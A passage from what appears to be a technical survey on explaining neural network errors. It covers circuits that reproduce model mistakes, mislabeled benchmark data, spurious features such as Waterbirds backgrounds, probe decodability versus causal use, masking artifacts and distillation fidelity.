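The rarity of errors does not explain the whole gap between agreement on errors and agreement on correct answers. Gemma-2 answered 38.4% of the multiple-choice science questions in one search set incorrectly, yet a circuit with 1% of its connections matched 80.3% of its correct answers and only 54.4% of its errors. Zhang, Geng and colleagues also gave errors half the total weight in ACDC's search on the indirect-object task. Agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7%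 to 91.0%.

Wrong answers may also have smaller margins between the top two candidates, so a small change to the network can reverse them. When the researchers compared right and wrong answers with similar margins, some gaps in how often circuits reproduced them disappeared. For Llama-3.1 on the harder science questions, one circuit matched 80.0% of all correct answers but only 46.7% of those with comparable margins, below the 54.9% it matched among errors. On the indirect-object task, every circuit in the table still reproduced errors less often than correct answers after this adjustment. One exception to the general pattern was an EAP-IG circuit that reproduced 69.4% of the errors and 65.6% of the correct answers in a task about completing Python documentation.

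Zhang, Geng and colleagues recovered missing parts of the hand-made circuit by searching for additions that would reproduce more of the model's errors. They restored 63 attention-head outputs, each at a particular position in the prompt. On 26,000 new prompts, the circuit's agreement with the model on errors rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Similar but random additions raised agreement on errors to at most 41.3%.

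Some of the restored heads carry information about the object in the sentence. The object is irrelevant to who receives it, so there is little reason to include these heads in a circuit built to explain correct answers. In 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors, replacing the information from that object with information from the word "snack" restored the correct name. This intervention is much better evidence of the heads' effect than the increase in agreement alone.

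### Wrong labels

Labels can also be wrong. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) re-annotated the validation set of ImageNet-1k, the standard test of image classifiers. They found that about 12% of the original labels are incorrect and that 3.8% of the images contain no object from any of the 1,000 classes. Researchers still mostly use the original labels from 2012.

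Suppose an annotator labels a tiger shark "hammerhead" and the network correctly answers "tiger shark". A per-image bottleneck that targets the label covers the markings that led to the correct answer and keeps anything that resembles a hammerhead. Someone who trusts the label would think the heatmap shows what the network overlooked. A bottleneck that targets the predicted class keeps the markings.

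Wrong labels also cast doubt on the 98.4% accuracy that Schulz and colleagues reached by fitting noise to each image. If 12% of the labels in their test were wrong, a network that matches 98.4% of the labels gives a wrong answer on at least 10% of the images. The network may already have given some of those wrong answers without the noise, but closer agreement with the labels does not always mean more correct answers.

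Wrong labels are especially common among apparent model errors. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that 36% of the images in *ImageNet-Hard*, a benchmark of images that models tend to get wrong, have a wrong label. Correcting for the judges' own mistakes raises the estimate to 44%, with an uncertainty range of 36% to 59%. The proportion for a single network will differ. ResNet-50 disagrees with about 24% of ImageNet's labels, so if 12% of the labels are wrong, wrong labels can account for at most half of its apparent errors. Even a researcher who uses the model's predictions as the target needs to check the labels before choosing which "errors" to explain.

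Random label errors do less damage to a bottleneck fitted to a whole dataset. In the earlier example, the core feature always matched the label and the spurious feature matched it 90% of the time. Flipping 12% of the labels at random lowers the core feature's information about the label from 1 bit to 0.47 and the spurious feature's from 0.53 to 0.29, so the core feature still ranks first. If the network stays the same, neither feature's information about the prediction changes. Systematic errors are more dangerous because a bottleneck can learn the annotators' mistake as if it were part of the task.

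The number of labels counted as wrong depends partly on how strict the criterion is. In a re-annotation of the object-detection dataset Pascal VOC, *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) found that most errors were missing boxes, many of them around small objects, and that few objects had the wrong class. Raising the required confidence from 0.5 to 0.8 lowered the count for every type of error. Some discrepancies involved small or partly hidden objects for which no single annotation was clearly right.

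### Images with more than one right answer

Volkov and colleagues found that 33.3% of ImageNet's validation images show objects from more than one class. Cai uses an image of this kind, which shows a boxer dog and a tiger cat. If the original label is "tiger cat" and the network predicts "boxer", the prediction counts as an error in the accuracy score even though both labels are correct.

Raising one class's softmax probability lowers the others. Cai found that GradCAM for the raw "tiger cat" score also highlighted the dog, whereas GradCAM for the probability did not. As the formula for the shark shows, the heatmap for the probability subtracts the evidence for "boxer". A bottleneck that minimizes the cross-entropy of a single class can likewise lower its loss by covering the other animal, so it tends to cover the dog when the target is "tiger cat" and the cat when the target is "boxer".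 If the target is a soft prediction that divides the probability between the two classes, keeping both animals visible helps lower the loss.

Where several people have labelled the same picture, their answers can also form a soft target. Suppose that six of ten annotators choose "boxer" and four choose "tiger cat", so the majority label is "boxer". Two networks both give "tiger cat" as their top answer:

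| Source of the answer | "Boxer" | "Tiger cat" | Divergence from the annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten annotators | 60% | 40% | 0 bits |
| Undecided network | 45% | 55% | 0.07 bits |
| Confident network | 2% | 98% | 2.43 bits |

Both networks are wrong by the majority label, but the undecided network's prediction is close to the distribution of the annotators' answers. For that network, using either the soft prediction or the annotators' answers as the target gives the bottleneck nearly the same incentive to keep information about both animals. For the confident network, the soft prediction groups the picture with obvious cats, while the annotators' answers group it with other pictures that people disagree about.

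People and the network can produce a similar split in the probabilities for different reasons. The annotators may disagree about which animal is the main subject, while the network may be unsure because the dog's fur resembles a cat's. If every annotator says "boxer" and the network is undecided, the uncertainty comes from the network. The bottleneck objective then rewards keeping the cause of that uncertainty if the target is the network's soft prediction, but not if the target is the annotators' answers.

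## Spurious features: present in the network or used by it

A network can misclassify a picture even though its internal activity contains enough information for the right answer. If a network classifies a picture of a mallard by the forest background, a new decoder trained on human labels may still find the bird's outline in the network's activity. A reader could then wrongly conclude that the network classifies the picture by the bird's shape.

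Researchers who train such decoders, called probes, have known about this problem for years, and *Before the Choice* (2026) traces some of the history. Ravichander and colleagues showed in 2021 that a probe can detect a property with high accuracy even when the model doesn't need it for its task. That same year, Elazar and colleagues removed a property and observed what changed, to distinguish information that can be decoded from information that affects behavior.

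### How the background can outweigh the bird

The standard experiments come from Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They found that a Waterbirds network's score for a class is roughly the sum of a score for the background and a score for the bird. Suppose a photo shows a mallard in a forest, and the forest adds 4 in favor of "landbird" while the mallard adds 2.5 in favor of "waterbird". The network then gives "landbird" a probability of 82%. If the weight on the background were a quarter as large and the mallard's contribution stayed the same, the network would instead give "waterbird" a probability of 82%.

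Training tends to produce this imbalance when the background is easier to learn. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) models a network as a core part and a spurious part, and proves that the spurious part learns faster early in training if its feature is common and stronger than the core feature. The spurious part then dominates the output.

### Retraining only the last layer

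Kirichenko and colleagues trained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on several versions of Waterbirds that differed in how often bird and background matched. They tested each network on normal pictures and on pictures of birds against plain grey.

| Training pictures | Worst-group accuracy, normal pictures | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
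| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

With the background removed, all four networks recognise the birds about equally well using their original output layers. Those layers therefore use the bird, but a misleading background can outweigh it. In the last row, the network that never saw a landscape while training on this task does about as badly on normal pictures as the one trained on 95% matches, so unfamiliar scenery alone can lower worst-group accuracy. The 38.4% is much stronger evidence that a network has learned to rely on the background.

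Kirichenko and colleagues then changed how the network weights its features, using a method they call deep feature reweighting:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way on the unbalanced training set.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze everything before it.
3. Take validation pictures in which all four combinations of bird and background are equally common.
4. Fit a new linear layer to the labels of these pictures, repeat with ten random balanced subsets, and average the weights.

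On the standard Waterbirds data, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy, again weighted by each group's share of the training set, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and the spurious feature is gender, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%.

The frozen layers did not change, so they must already have carried the information about the bird. If a decoder is right at least 92.9% of the time in every group, then by Fano's inequality its input carries at least 0.63 bits of information about the label on a set with groups of equal size.

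Pretraining may account for some of this on Waterbirds, since ImageNet contains many kinds of bird. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore trained smaller networks from scratch on pictures with two halves. The top half showed the easy, spurious feature, a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom half showed the core feature, such as a coat or a dress. When the halves always matched in training, worst-group accuracy on mismatched pictures was 0%. Yet a linear decoder trained on balanced data could recover the coat or dress from the final convolutional layer with high accuracy.

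This did not work for every pair. When the bottom half showed a car or a truck from CIFAR-10, the core feature could be decoded with high accuracy if the halves matched 99% or 95% of the time, but not if they always matched.

### What each target would report on Waterbirds

None of these experiments fitted an information bottleneck, but the accuracies allow a rough estimate. Suppose the four groups are equally common, the network gets 99% of the matching pictures right, and its accuracy doesn't depend on the kind of bird. The two features then carry the following information:

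| Target | Information from the bird | Information from the background |
|---|---|---|
| Label, for any network | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Hard prediction, 75% right on mismatched pictures | 0.44 bits | 0.04 bits |
| Hard prediction, 38.4% right on mismatched pictures | 0.10 bits | 0.28 bits |

The label target produces the same result for both networks. The prediction target ranks the background first only for the network that gets fewer than half of the mismatched pictures right. It ranks the bird first for the more accurate network, whose worst group resembles that of the ordinary Waterbirds network. This is reasonable, because the bird determines most of that network's answers on balanced pictures.

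Even with the prediction as its target, a bottleneck could miss the background in the more accurate network. Once the bottleneck has kept the bird, the background adds 0.11 bits about the prediction but takes 1 more bit to keep, so the bottleneck keeps it only if β is below 0.11. With the label as the target, the bottleneck discards the background at any positive β.

In the grey-background test, removing the background raised worst-group accuracy from 73.8% to 93.7%. This suggests that a label-target bottleneck using the network's own later layers could lower its loss on mismatched pictures by covering the background, much as it covered the tail in the tiger shark example.

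### The data and the decoder also matter

Retraining on labels does not automatically make the network rely on the bird. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) asked why retraining sometimes seemed to help even when the held-out data was as unbalanced as the training data. Their measurements did not support their first hypothesis, that ordinary training squeezes the features of each class together and fresh data avoids this.

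They then varied the size of the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the majority groups, separately for each of the two training stages. Retraining gave a significant improvement only when the second stage had better-balanced groups than the first. Without rebalancing, it either lowered worst-group accuracy or left it within one standard deviation of ordinary training.

The balance of the data can change which feature the best label decoder uses. Suppose a layer gives only a yes-or-no reading of the bird that is right 93% of the time, while the background matches the label 95% of the time. If their errors are independent and the classes are balanced, the background is right in 59% of the cases where the two disagree, so the best label decoder for that data follows the background. When backgrounds are balanced across classes, the background carries no information about the label, and the best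 decoder uses only the bird. A label-target bottleneck fitted to the original training distribution could therefore keep the background.

The form of the decoder also matters. In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) studied linear decoders with a penalty on large weights. A direction along which the activations vary a lot needs only a small weight to affect the decoder's output, so the penalty favors it. In their synthetic data, the spurious feature is five times as large as the core one, so the penalty for using it to the same effect is 1/25 as large.

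Whitening removes this advantage by decorrelating the activations and giving them equal variance in every direction. On Waterbirds, it raised the decoder's worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points without background labels. Whitening is reversible in principle and adds no information about the label, so the gain came from a change in which features the decoder could easily use. On MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs where negation words are the spurious feature, the change was not statistically significant. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation may not be a "simple" feature in this sense.

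### When gender and profession coincide

Balanced data may not exist. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) studied this case with Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. Their "ambiguous" training set contained only male professors and female nurses. The intended task was to recognise the profession, but gender predicted every label just as well. A separate balanced set contained equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

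A linear classifier was trained on the ambiguous set, on top of Pythia-70M, a small language model. On the balanced set, the classifier's output matched the profession 61.9% of the time and the gender 87.4% of the time.

Their method, SHIFT, looks for the features that affect the output and lets a person remove the unwanted ones. It uses sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features drawn from a large dictionary. Many of these features are easier for people to interpret than individual neurons. The method works as follows:

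1. For each feature f, estimate its effect on the classifier's loss for the training label, −log C(y|x), where C(y|x) is the probability the classifier gives that label.
2. Keep the features with large effects. This produced a circuit of 67 features.
3. Have a person inspect each feature by looking at the text that activates it most strongly and the words whose probabilities it changes.
4. Set the features judged irrelevant to the task to zero.
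5. If desired, retrain the classifier on the ambiguous set.

The effect in the first step is

m(x with f set to 0) − m(x),

where m is the loss. Testing every feature separately would take too long, so Marks and colleagues approximated the effect from gradients at ten points between the feature's normal value and zero.

Because the loss contains the training label, this method belongs with those that combine a label target with the network's own later layers, not with those that use a pure prediction target. A new decoder trained on the ambiguous set could have used either gender or profession, regardless of which one the classifier used. Marks and colleagues measured effects on the classifier itself, which limited the search to features that affected its output.

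They judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant, including some that promote female-associated words in biographies of women. Removing these 55 had a large effect. All the figures below are for the balanced set, where the predictions of a classifier that ignored gender would match gender about 50% of the time.

| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Worst group, profession |
|---|---|---|---|
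| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed by human judgement | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained on the ambiguous set | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features removed using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on the balanced set | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Retraining worked even though the labels were still ambiguous. With most of the gender signal gone, the classifier had to use other features to fit them.

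The third step required human judgement. On the ambiguous set, gender and profession agree in every biography, so neither target can separate them, as in the coin example at 100% agreement. Measuring effects on the output can show that the classifier uses a feature, but not whether people want it to. The people inspecting the features supplied the knowledge that the task was about profession.

They did not need extra labelled biographies to choose the features. An automatic selection that did use such biographies removed the 55 features with the strongest effect on gender accuracy in the balanced set. It gave the same profession accuracy as their choices but a lower worst-group accuracy.

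The two targets would give different results on the balanced set. Profession carries 1 bit of information about the label, and gender carries none. If the classifier's errors are equally common in both directions, gender carries about 0.45 bits about the classifier's hard prediction and profession only 0.04. Removing the 55 features changes these figures to less than 0.01 bits for gender and 0.49 for profession. The figures for the prediction are calculated from the accuracies, as Marks and colleagues did not fit a bottleneck.

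Later studies improved parts of the method but kept the human step. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) used sparse autoencoders specialised for rarer concepts. Before retraining, this raised worst-group accuracy from 76.0% to 88.5%. After retraining, there was little difference (89.5% against 89.0%). *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) found circuits with fewer features in much less time, but still identified the gender-related features by hand.

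*SAEBench* (2025) turned the experiment into a benchmark for sparse autoencoders. Its score is the accuracy gained by removing features, as a fraction of the largest possible gain, which comes from a classifier trained on balanced data. By the same formula, Marks and colleagues' removal step recovered (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or about 86%, of the possible gain in profession accuracy.

If some examples break the correlation, part of the screening can be done by comparing labels with predictions. *UNMASK* (2026) looks for texts that contain a suspicious cue but do not have the label that usually goes with it. If the classifier still predicts the usual label more often than it does without the cue, *UNMASK* tests the cue further. The ambiguous set has no such texts, because every woman in it is a nurse and every man is a professor.

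### Measuring present and used information in one network

Some recent studies have measured both what a probe can decode from a network and what affects that network's output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision transformers, which process an image as a series of patches called tokens, on a counting task. In the final layer, a probe could easily decode the count from the object tokens, but replacing their activations did not affect the prediction. In the middle layers, replacing these activations could change the prediction, even though a probe recovered little about the count from them.

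A bottleneck trained to predict the labels with a new decoder would probably favor the final-layer tokens, which this network did not use. Changing only the target, from the labels to the network's own predictions, might not solve the problem. If the network counts correctly, its predictions match the labels, so the same tokens also carry information about its predictions, and a new decoder could extract it.

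*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) ranked individual sparse features in a language model that answered true or false, first by how strongly a probe read them and then by how sensitive the model's true–false margin was to them. Removing features that ranked highly on both lists changed many more answers than removing random features or features important only to the probe. The probe had therefore found some features that mattered to the output and others that mattered much less.

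The separation between features present in the network and features it used was stronger in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), which studied a recurrent network on Sudoku, mazes and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Linear probes could decode many properties of the puzzles, such as constraints and object boundaries, but the directions they used had no special influence on the network's computation.

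### Information worth recovering

As with the amplified attention heads, labels are the better target when last-layer retraining is used to repair a network. A decoder trained to predict the labels corrected most of the errors on mismatched pictures, which a decoder trained to predict the network's original outputs would have learned to reproduce.

Comparing the targets can also help locate the problem. If a layer carries much more information about the label than the prediction does, later processing has lost or failed to use some of it. On balanced Waterbirds pictures, the last layer's features carry at least 0.63 bits about the label. Under the assumptions used earlier, the original hard prediction carries about 0.44 bits, so at least 0.19 bits could be recovered.

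Such a gap need not come entirely from the network's internal layers. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives an example with a binary label Y and two final scores, 0 for class zero and Y − 2 for class one. The second score is always negative, so the network always chooses class zero, and its hard prediction carries no information about the label. But the second score is −2 when Y = 0 and −1 when Y = 1, so it reveals the label exactly, and adding 1.5 to it would make every prediction correct.

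A soft target would barely help here, because a sample from the output probabilities carries only about 0.03 bits about the label, although the scores carry the full bit. To find where information is lost, a researcher should therefore compare decoders for the internal state, the scores and the final answer. *Decodable In-Context State* recommends testing them on the same trials, including those the model gets wrong, and on a separate prompt template.

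Karim and colleagues examined a language model's errors in a task that required choosing the right value among competing ones. When the model gave the wrong value, a probe on its final layer recovered the right one 73.9% of the time, about 37 times the chance rate. They converted accuracies into rough information values of 0.65 bits for the model's output and 3.35 bits for the probe. The probe's value comes only from error trials, so the difference between the two is not a proper estimate of the unused information. The probe's accuracy on those trials is clearer evidence that much of this information was recoverable.

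Labels can also help find factual knowledge that a model does not express. *Inside-Out* (2025) trained a probe on 2,000 questions to tell from a model's hidden state whether a proposed answer was correct. It filtered out training questions whose facts overlapped with those in the test, which made it harder for the probe to succeed by learning the answers itself. The model's own predictions would be an unsuitable target for this search because they would reward information about whatever answer the model already gives.

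*Probing the Probes* (2025) found that label probes for a concept often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on features that merely accompany it. For example, a probe for waterbirds might detect water, and its accuracy would then overstate how much the network encodes about the birds.

*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) compares a language model's yes-or-no answers about cause and effect with a linear readout of its hidden state, using controls to guard against spurious features. The readout must recover the right answer, and it must reverse when a minimal change to the question reverses the causal direction. Random and sham readouts of the same form must perform at chance. The paper defines the gap as the readout's accuracy minus the model's accuracy on the same questions. The researchers chose the layer using only commonsense questions, so they could not pick one because it happened to produce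 the largest gap on questions that contradict common sense.

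## Inputs unlike the training data

Unlike balanced test sets and label probes, a prediction target doesn't require labelled inputs, because a network produces an output for any input of the right size. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, ran a digit classifier on pictures of clothes, and it classified a dress as an 8. No digit is correct for a dress, so a label target is undefined here, but a bottleneck with a prediction target can still be used to find whatever led to the 8. A prediction target also helps when labels could be obtained but cost too much, as with medical scans that only a specialist can read.

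*What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) extends the idea to networks trained without labels. It uses an internal representation as the target and searches for a small set of pixels that keeps this representation nearly unchanged. Different target representations gave different sets of pixels.

The choice of inputs also affects the result, because mutual information depends on the input distribution. In the earlier example, a sticker forces a classifier to output 0. For the same network, the sticker's presence gives about 0.01 bits of information about the prediction when 1% of the pictures have it. This rises to 0.31 bits if a researcher pastes the sticker onto half the pictures, and falls to zero if every picture has it, because the output then never varies. Artificial inputs can therefore expose a rare feature, but they can also give a high score to a pattern that almost never matters on ordinary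 inputs.

### Pixels that are enough for the network but not for people

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, looked for the smallest parts of an image that keep a classifier confident. On CIFAR-10, they repeatedly replaced a pixel with the average pixel value, each time choosing the pixel whose removal least reduced the network's confidence in its predicted class. They stopped when 5% of the pixels remained, about 51 out of 1,024. They used the predicted class because, for images the network had misclassified, using the true class would have leaked information about the label into the masked images.

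The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images. The first three columns of figures are for networks trained on full images.

| Network | Full images | 5% of pixels, selected | 5% of pixels, random | New network, trained and tested on selected pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% | 92.5% |
| ResNet-18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% | 95.0% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% | 92.6% |

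Four people who saw only the selected pixels of 100 images named the right class 19.2% of the time, compared with roughly 94% for people who see full images. The networks had classified all 100 full images correctly with at least 99% confidence.

On ImageNet, the standard network Inception v3 needed on average only 9% of an image to stay 90% confident. These pixels were often outside the object. For a pizza, they traced the plate and the table, and for a giant panda, they included bamboo.

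Using the label as the target would not rule out such patterns. When the network is right, the label and the hard prediction are the same, so a bottleneck that uses the network's own later layers could keep the same 51 pixels with either target. The annotator chose the label after seeing the whole picture, and most people could not have chosen it from those pixels.

Carter and colleagues conclude that the selected pixels contain real statistical patterns, because new networks trained on them did well on test images. However, the selection depends on the full image and on the first network's prediction, so the positions of the selected pixels alone may reveal the class. Random pixels avoid this problem, and new networks trained on a random 5% of pixels still reached 50% to 54% accuracy, five times the chance rate. A few scattered pixels therefore carry information about the class, but probably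 less than the table suggests.

The selected pixels also work mainly for the network that selected them. One ResNet-18 classified its own subsets with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet-18, trained the same way from a different random start, classified them with only 25.8% accuracy. Carter and colleagues take this to mean that different networks learn to use different patterns. Alternatively, the search may exploit the way one particular network happens to respond to a nearly blank image. The networks trained on full images performed at chance on randomly selected pixels, so they do not process masked images normally.

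### Training on altered images

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested for patterns invisible to people without removing any pixels:

1. Take a training picture, for example of a cat, and choose a class for it, either at random or by a fixed rule such as "cat becomes dog".
2. Change the pixels very slightly until an ordinary network predicts the chosen class.
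3. Label the altered picture with that class. To a person it still shows a cat, so the label looks wrong.
4. Train a new network on these pictures only, and test it on ordinary pictures with their ordinary labels.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, class set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

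The last row is the most surprising. Under the fixed rule, everything a person can see in the pictures suggests the wrong class. A network that learned from the visible animal would call every cat a dog and fail the test, yet the new network scored over four times the chance rate on CIFAR-10. The alterations must therefore contain patterns that also occur in ordinary pictures and help to classify them. Ilyas and colleagues call these patterns non-robust features because a tiny change to a picture can reverse them.

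Suppose pictures are altered so that a network assigns them randomly chosen classes. What a person can see in them then carries nearly all the information about the original label and almost none about the network's prediction, and the reverse is true of the alteration. In ordinary pictures, both visible and invisible patterns correlate with the label, so even a bottleneck that targets human labels may keep patterns that no annotator could see. Ilyas and colleagues argue that as long as networks rely on such patterns, an explanation cannot be both faithful to the network and meaningful to people.

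One alternative explanation of the result is that the alterations contain faint traces of ordinary, robust features. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) showed that such traces could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy in the random-class version. They explain the fixed-rule result less well, because they would have to influence the model more than the animal visible in the image does.

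Wallace showed that the alterations are not necessary. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for two epochs, to 63.1% test accuracy, and kept only the 18,768 training images it misclassified. A new network trained on these unaltered images, with the wrong predictions as labels, reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test set. Wallace concluded that both experiments are a kind of distillation, in which the first network's predictions pass on what it has learned, even when they are wrong.

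Ilyas and colleagues replied that this agrees with their account. Suppose the first network associates green backgrounds with frogs and so labels a horse in a field "frog". The new network learns the same association, which helps it recognise real frogs. On this view, a network's errors contain evidence about the features it uses.

Not every alteration involves a pattern in the data. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed alterations that fool one network but not others and that teach a new network nothing useful. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, replicated this result and the original one. They then gave the altered pictures the same random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in training. Ordinary altered pictures kept the wrong class 95.1% of the time, while those designed to fool one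 network returned to their original class 85.7% of the time. The weakest attacks often exploited quirks of one network, while stronger ones mostly changed features of the data.

A bottleneck that targets the model's predictions would keep both kinds of alteration, since both determine the output. To tell them apart, Crawford and colleagues measure how much an alteration changes the average output of four more networks that differ only in their random starting weights. If that average barely changes, the alteration probably relies on a quirk of the original network.

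The features that networks share may depend on how the networks were trained. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that non-robust features are useful for learning from labels but much less useful for several methods that train without labels.

### Whether masked inputs give a fair test

Masking can itself create inputs that the network never saw in training. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, examine this problem for text classifiers. They measure an explanation's sufficiency by

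f(x)_ŷ − f(masked x)_ŷ,

the fall in the probability of the predicted class ŷ when only the selected words remain. A low value means that those words are enough to keep the network confident. The measure uses a prediction target, so choosing that target does not avoid the problem.

Their simplest example is BERT, a language model, trained to classify single words as positive or negative. To measure a word's importance, a researcher replaces it with a mask symbol and compares the two outputs. But the symbol never appeared in the sentiment training data, so the output for it depends largely on the model's pretraining, its settings and the random seed. These factors affect every word's importance score. People expect the score to reflect what the model learned about words from the data, so the explanation misleads them about what it measures.

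Hase and colleagues accept that, for a given trained network, the masking caused the change in output and the output on the masked input is real behaviour. The problem is treating that behaviour as evidence of how the network processes ordinary text.

They removed the same random words in five ways and measured how much accuracy fell. The method made a large difference. Using the mask symbol, or preventing the network from attending to the removed words, generally worked best. On movie reviews, replacing the words with zeros lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than using the mask symbol did.

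### What the remedies change

Hase and colleagues recommend training the network on masked inputs. For each training text, they add a copy that keeps 5% to 50% of the words and has the same label. Accuracy on ordinary text fell by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets, while accuracy on masked text rose by up to 22.9 points.

The retrained network also gave different explanations. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, Hase and colleagues searched at random for words that would keep the network confident. Keeping only the best words found raised the ordinary network's confidence by 1.5 points but lowered the retrained network's by 15.4 points. They argue that extreme confidence is easier to produce with unfamiliar inputs, which would also help explain Carter and colleagues' tiny subsets. However, the difference between the networks was much smaller on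 the other datasets, and retraining may also have changed which words the network needs.

The larger drawback is that the explanation describes the retrained network. That is fine if people will use that network, but it doesn't explain one already in service. The retraining in Liu and colleagues' XCR has the same limitation. Hase and colleagues themselves criticise EVAL-X, which trains a separate network to judge explanations, because the judge may not behave like the network under study. Their method also trains the network to match human labels on masked text, so even an explanation that targets the model's own predictions partly reflects that training.

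Another remedy is to leave the network unchanged and fill the gaps with realistic content. A generative model generates several versions of the missing part, and the researcher averages the network's outputs over them. The drawback is that the explanation then also reflects what the generative model has learned.

Suppose a bird classifier uses only the background and correctly classifies a waterbird on a lake. A researcher keeps the bird and replaces the background. If the new background comes from a generative model that has learned the Waterbirds training data, it shows water 95% of the time because the bird is a waterbird, so the classifier usually still predicts "waterbird". The bird then appears nearly sufficient for the prediction, although the classifier ignores it. If the researcher instead draws backgrounds at random from the training set, only 26% show water, and the prediction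 usually changes.

*A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019) makes this dependence explicit by defining relevance relative to a chosen distribution for the missing parts. They are filled in independently of what remains, as with the random backgrounds. The resulting combinations can look unnatural, but this choice avoids giving the bird credit for the background. Realistic filling can also lower accuracy more than other methods do. In Hase and colleagues' comparison, it was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method, perhaps because a plausible new word can change what a sentence means.

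*Information Bottleneck Attribution for Visual Explanations of Diagnosis and Prognosis* (2021) and *Explaining COVID-19 and Thoracic Pathology Model Predictions by Identifying Informative Input Features* (2021) both use Schulz and colleagues' bottleneck, whose matched noise requires no retraining. The explanation therefore describes the original network, but the later layers may still receive unusual activations.

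Schulz and colleagues say that the noise should preserve the variance of the input to the next layer. Their mixture of signal and noise does so only when λ is 0 or 1. For an activation with variance σ² and independent noise with the same variance, the mixture has variance

[λ² + (1 − λ)²]σ²,

which is only half the normal value at λ = 0.5. Noise drawn separately for each feature also destroys the correlations between features. If a layer normally represents wings and feathers together, noise can produce one without the other. A preserved prediction then shows that the remaining signal is enough under this noise, and it may not show how the layers combine features on a clean image.

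*DD-CAM* (2026) looks for a set of units in a late layer that preserves the predicted class when the other units are set to zero, and from which no single unit can be removed without changing that class. The paper argues that zero is a well-defined replacement value inside the network, but not in the input. Even so, a layer with most of its units at zero may be far from any activations a real image produces.

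### Whether a student agrees with its teacher

A new decoder avoids part of this problem because it is trained on masked or noisy inputs. It is useful as an explanation only if it agrees with the original network. Research on distillation can test whether such agreement is achievable, since student networks are also trained to match another network.

Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, measured how often a student and its teacher choose the same class. Agreement exceeded 99% on handwritten digits, with a small network as the teacher and many extra images. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-56 imitating another ResNet-56 agreed with it on fewer than 80% of test images, even with 50,000 artificial images added to the training set. The best agreement for a student imitating the average of five such networks was 86%.

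Even these figures are too high as a measure of how much the student learned about its own teacher. Stanton and colleagues trained other students to imitate a different teacher, and these often agreed with the first teacher nearly as well as its own students did. Much of the agreement therefore comes from both networks getting the same images right. A decoder trained on the labels would also agree with the network on those images, so a high score does not prove that a new decoder has learned what is particular to that network.

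The students in these experiments were large enough to match their teachers. When student and teacher have the same architecture, copying the teacher's weights gives a perfect match, but ordinary training doesn't reach this solution. In a test with ResNet-20, agreement on the training images was 79% after 300 passes through the data and 83% after 5,000. It rose to nearly 100% only when the student's starting weights were a mix of random values and the teacher's final weights, with the teacher's share at least 37.5%.

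*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also reports that agreement between students and teachers always fell short of 100%, although on small datasets students that agreed more with their teachers gained more from distillation. In language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak link between agreement and the student's performance. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that a student's retained test score should not be the default evidence that distillation succeeded. The same caution applies when the only reported result for an explanation method is its decoder's accuracy.

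The size of the student can also matter. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) studied networks that classify jets, the sprays of particles produced in a collider. Distillation brought the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's in all 30 pairs in its main comparison, cutting the divergence by more than half on average. But a student with only a thousand parameters was as far from its teacher with distillation as without it. On some jets, distillation also pulled students towards the teacher's mistakes, which would be an advantage for a decoder meant to explain the teacher.

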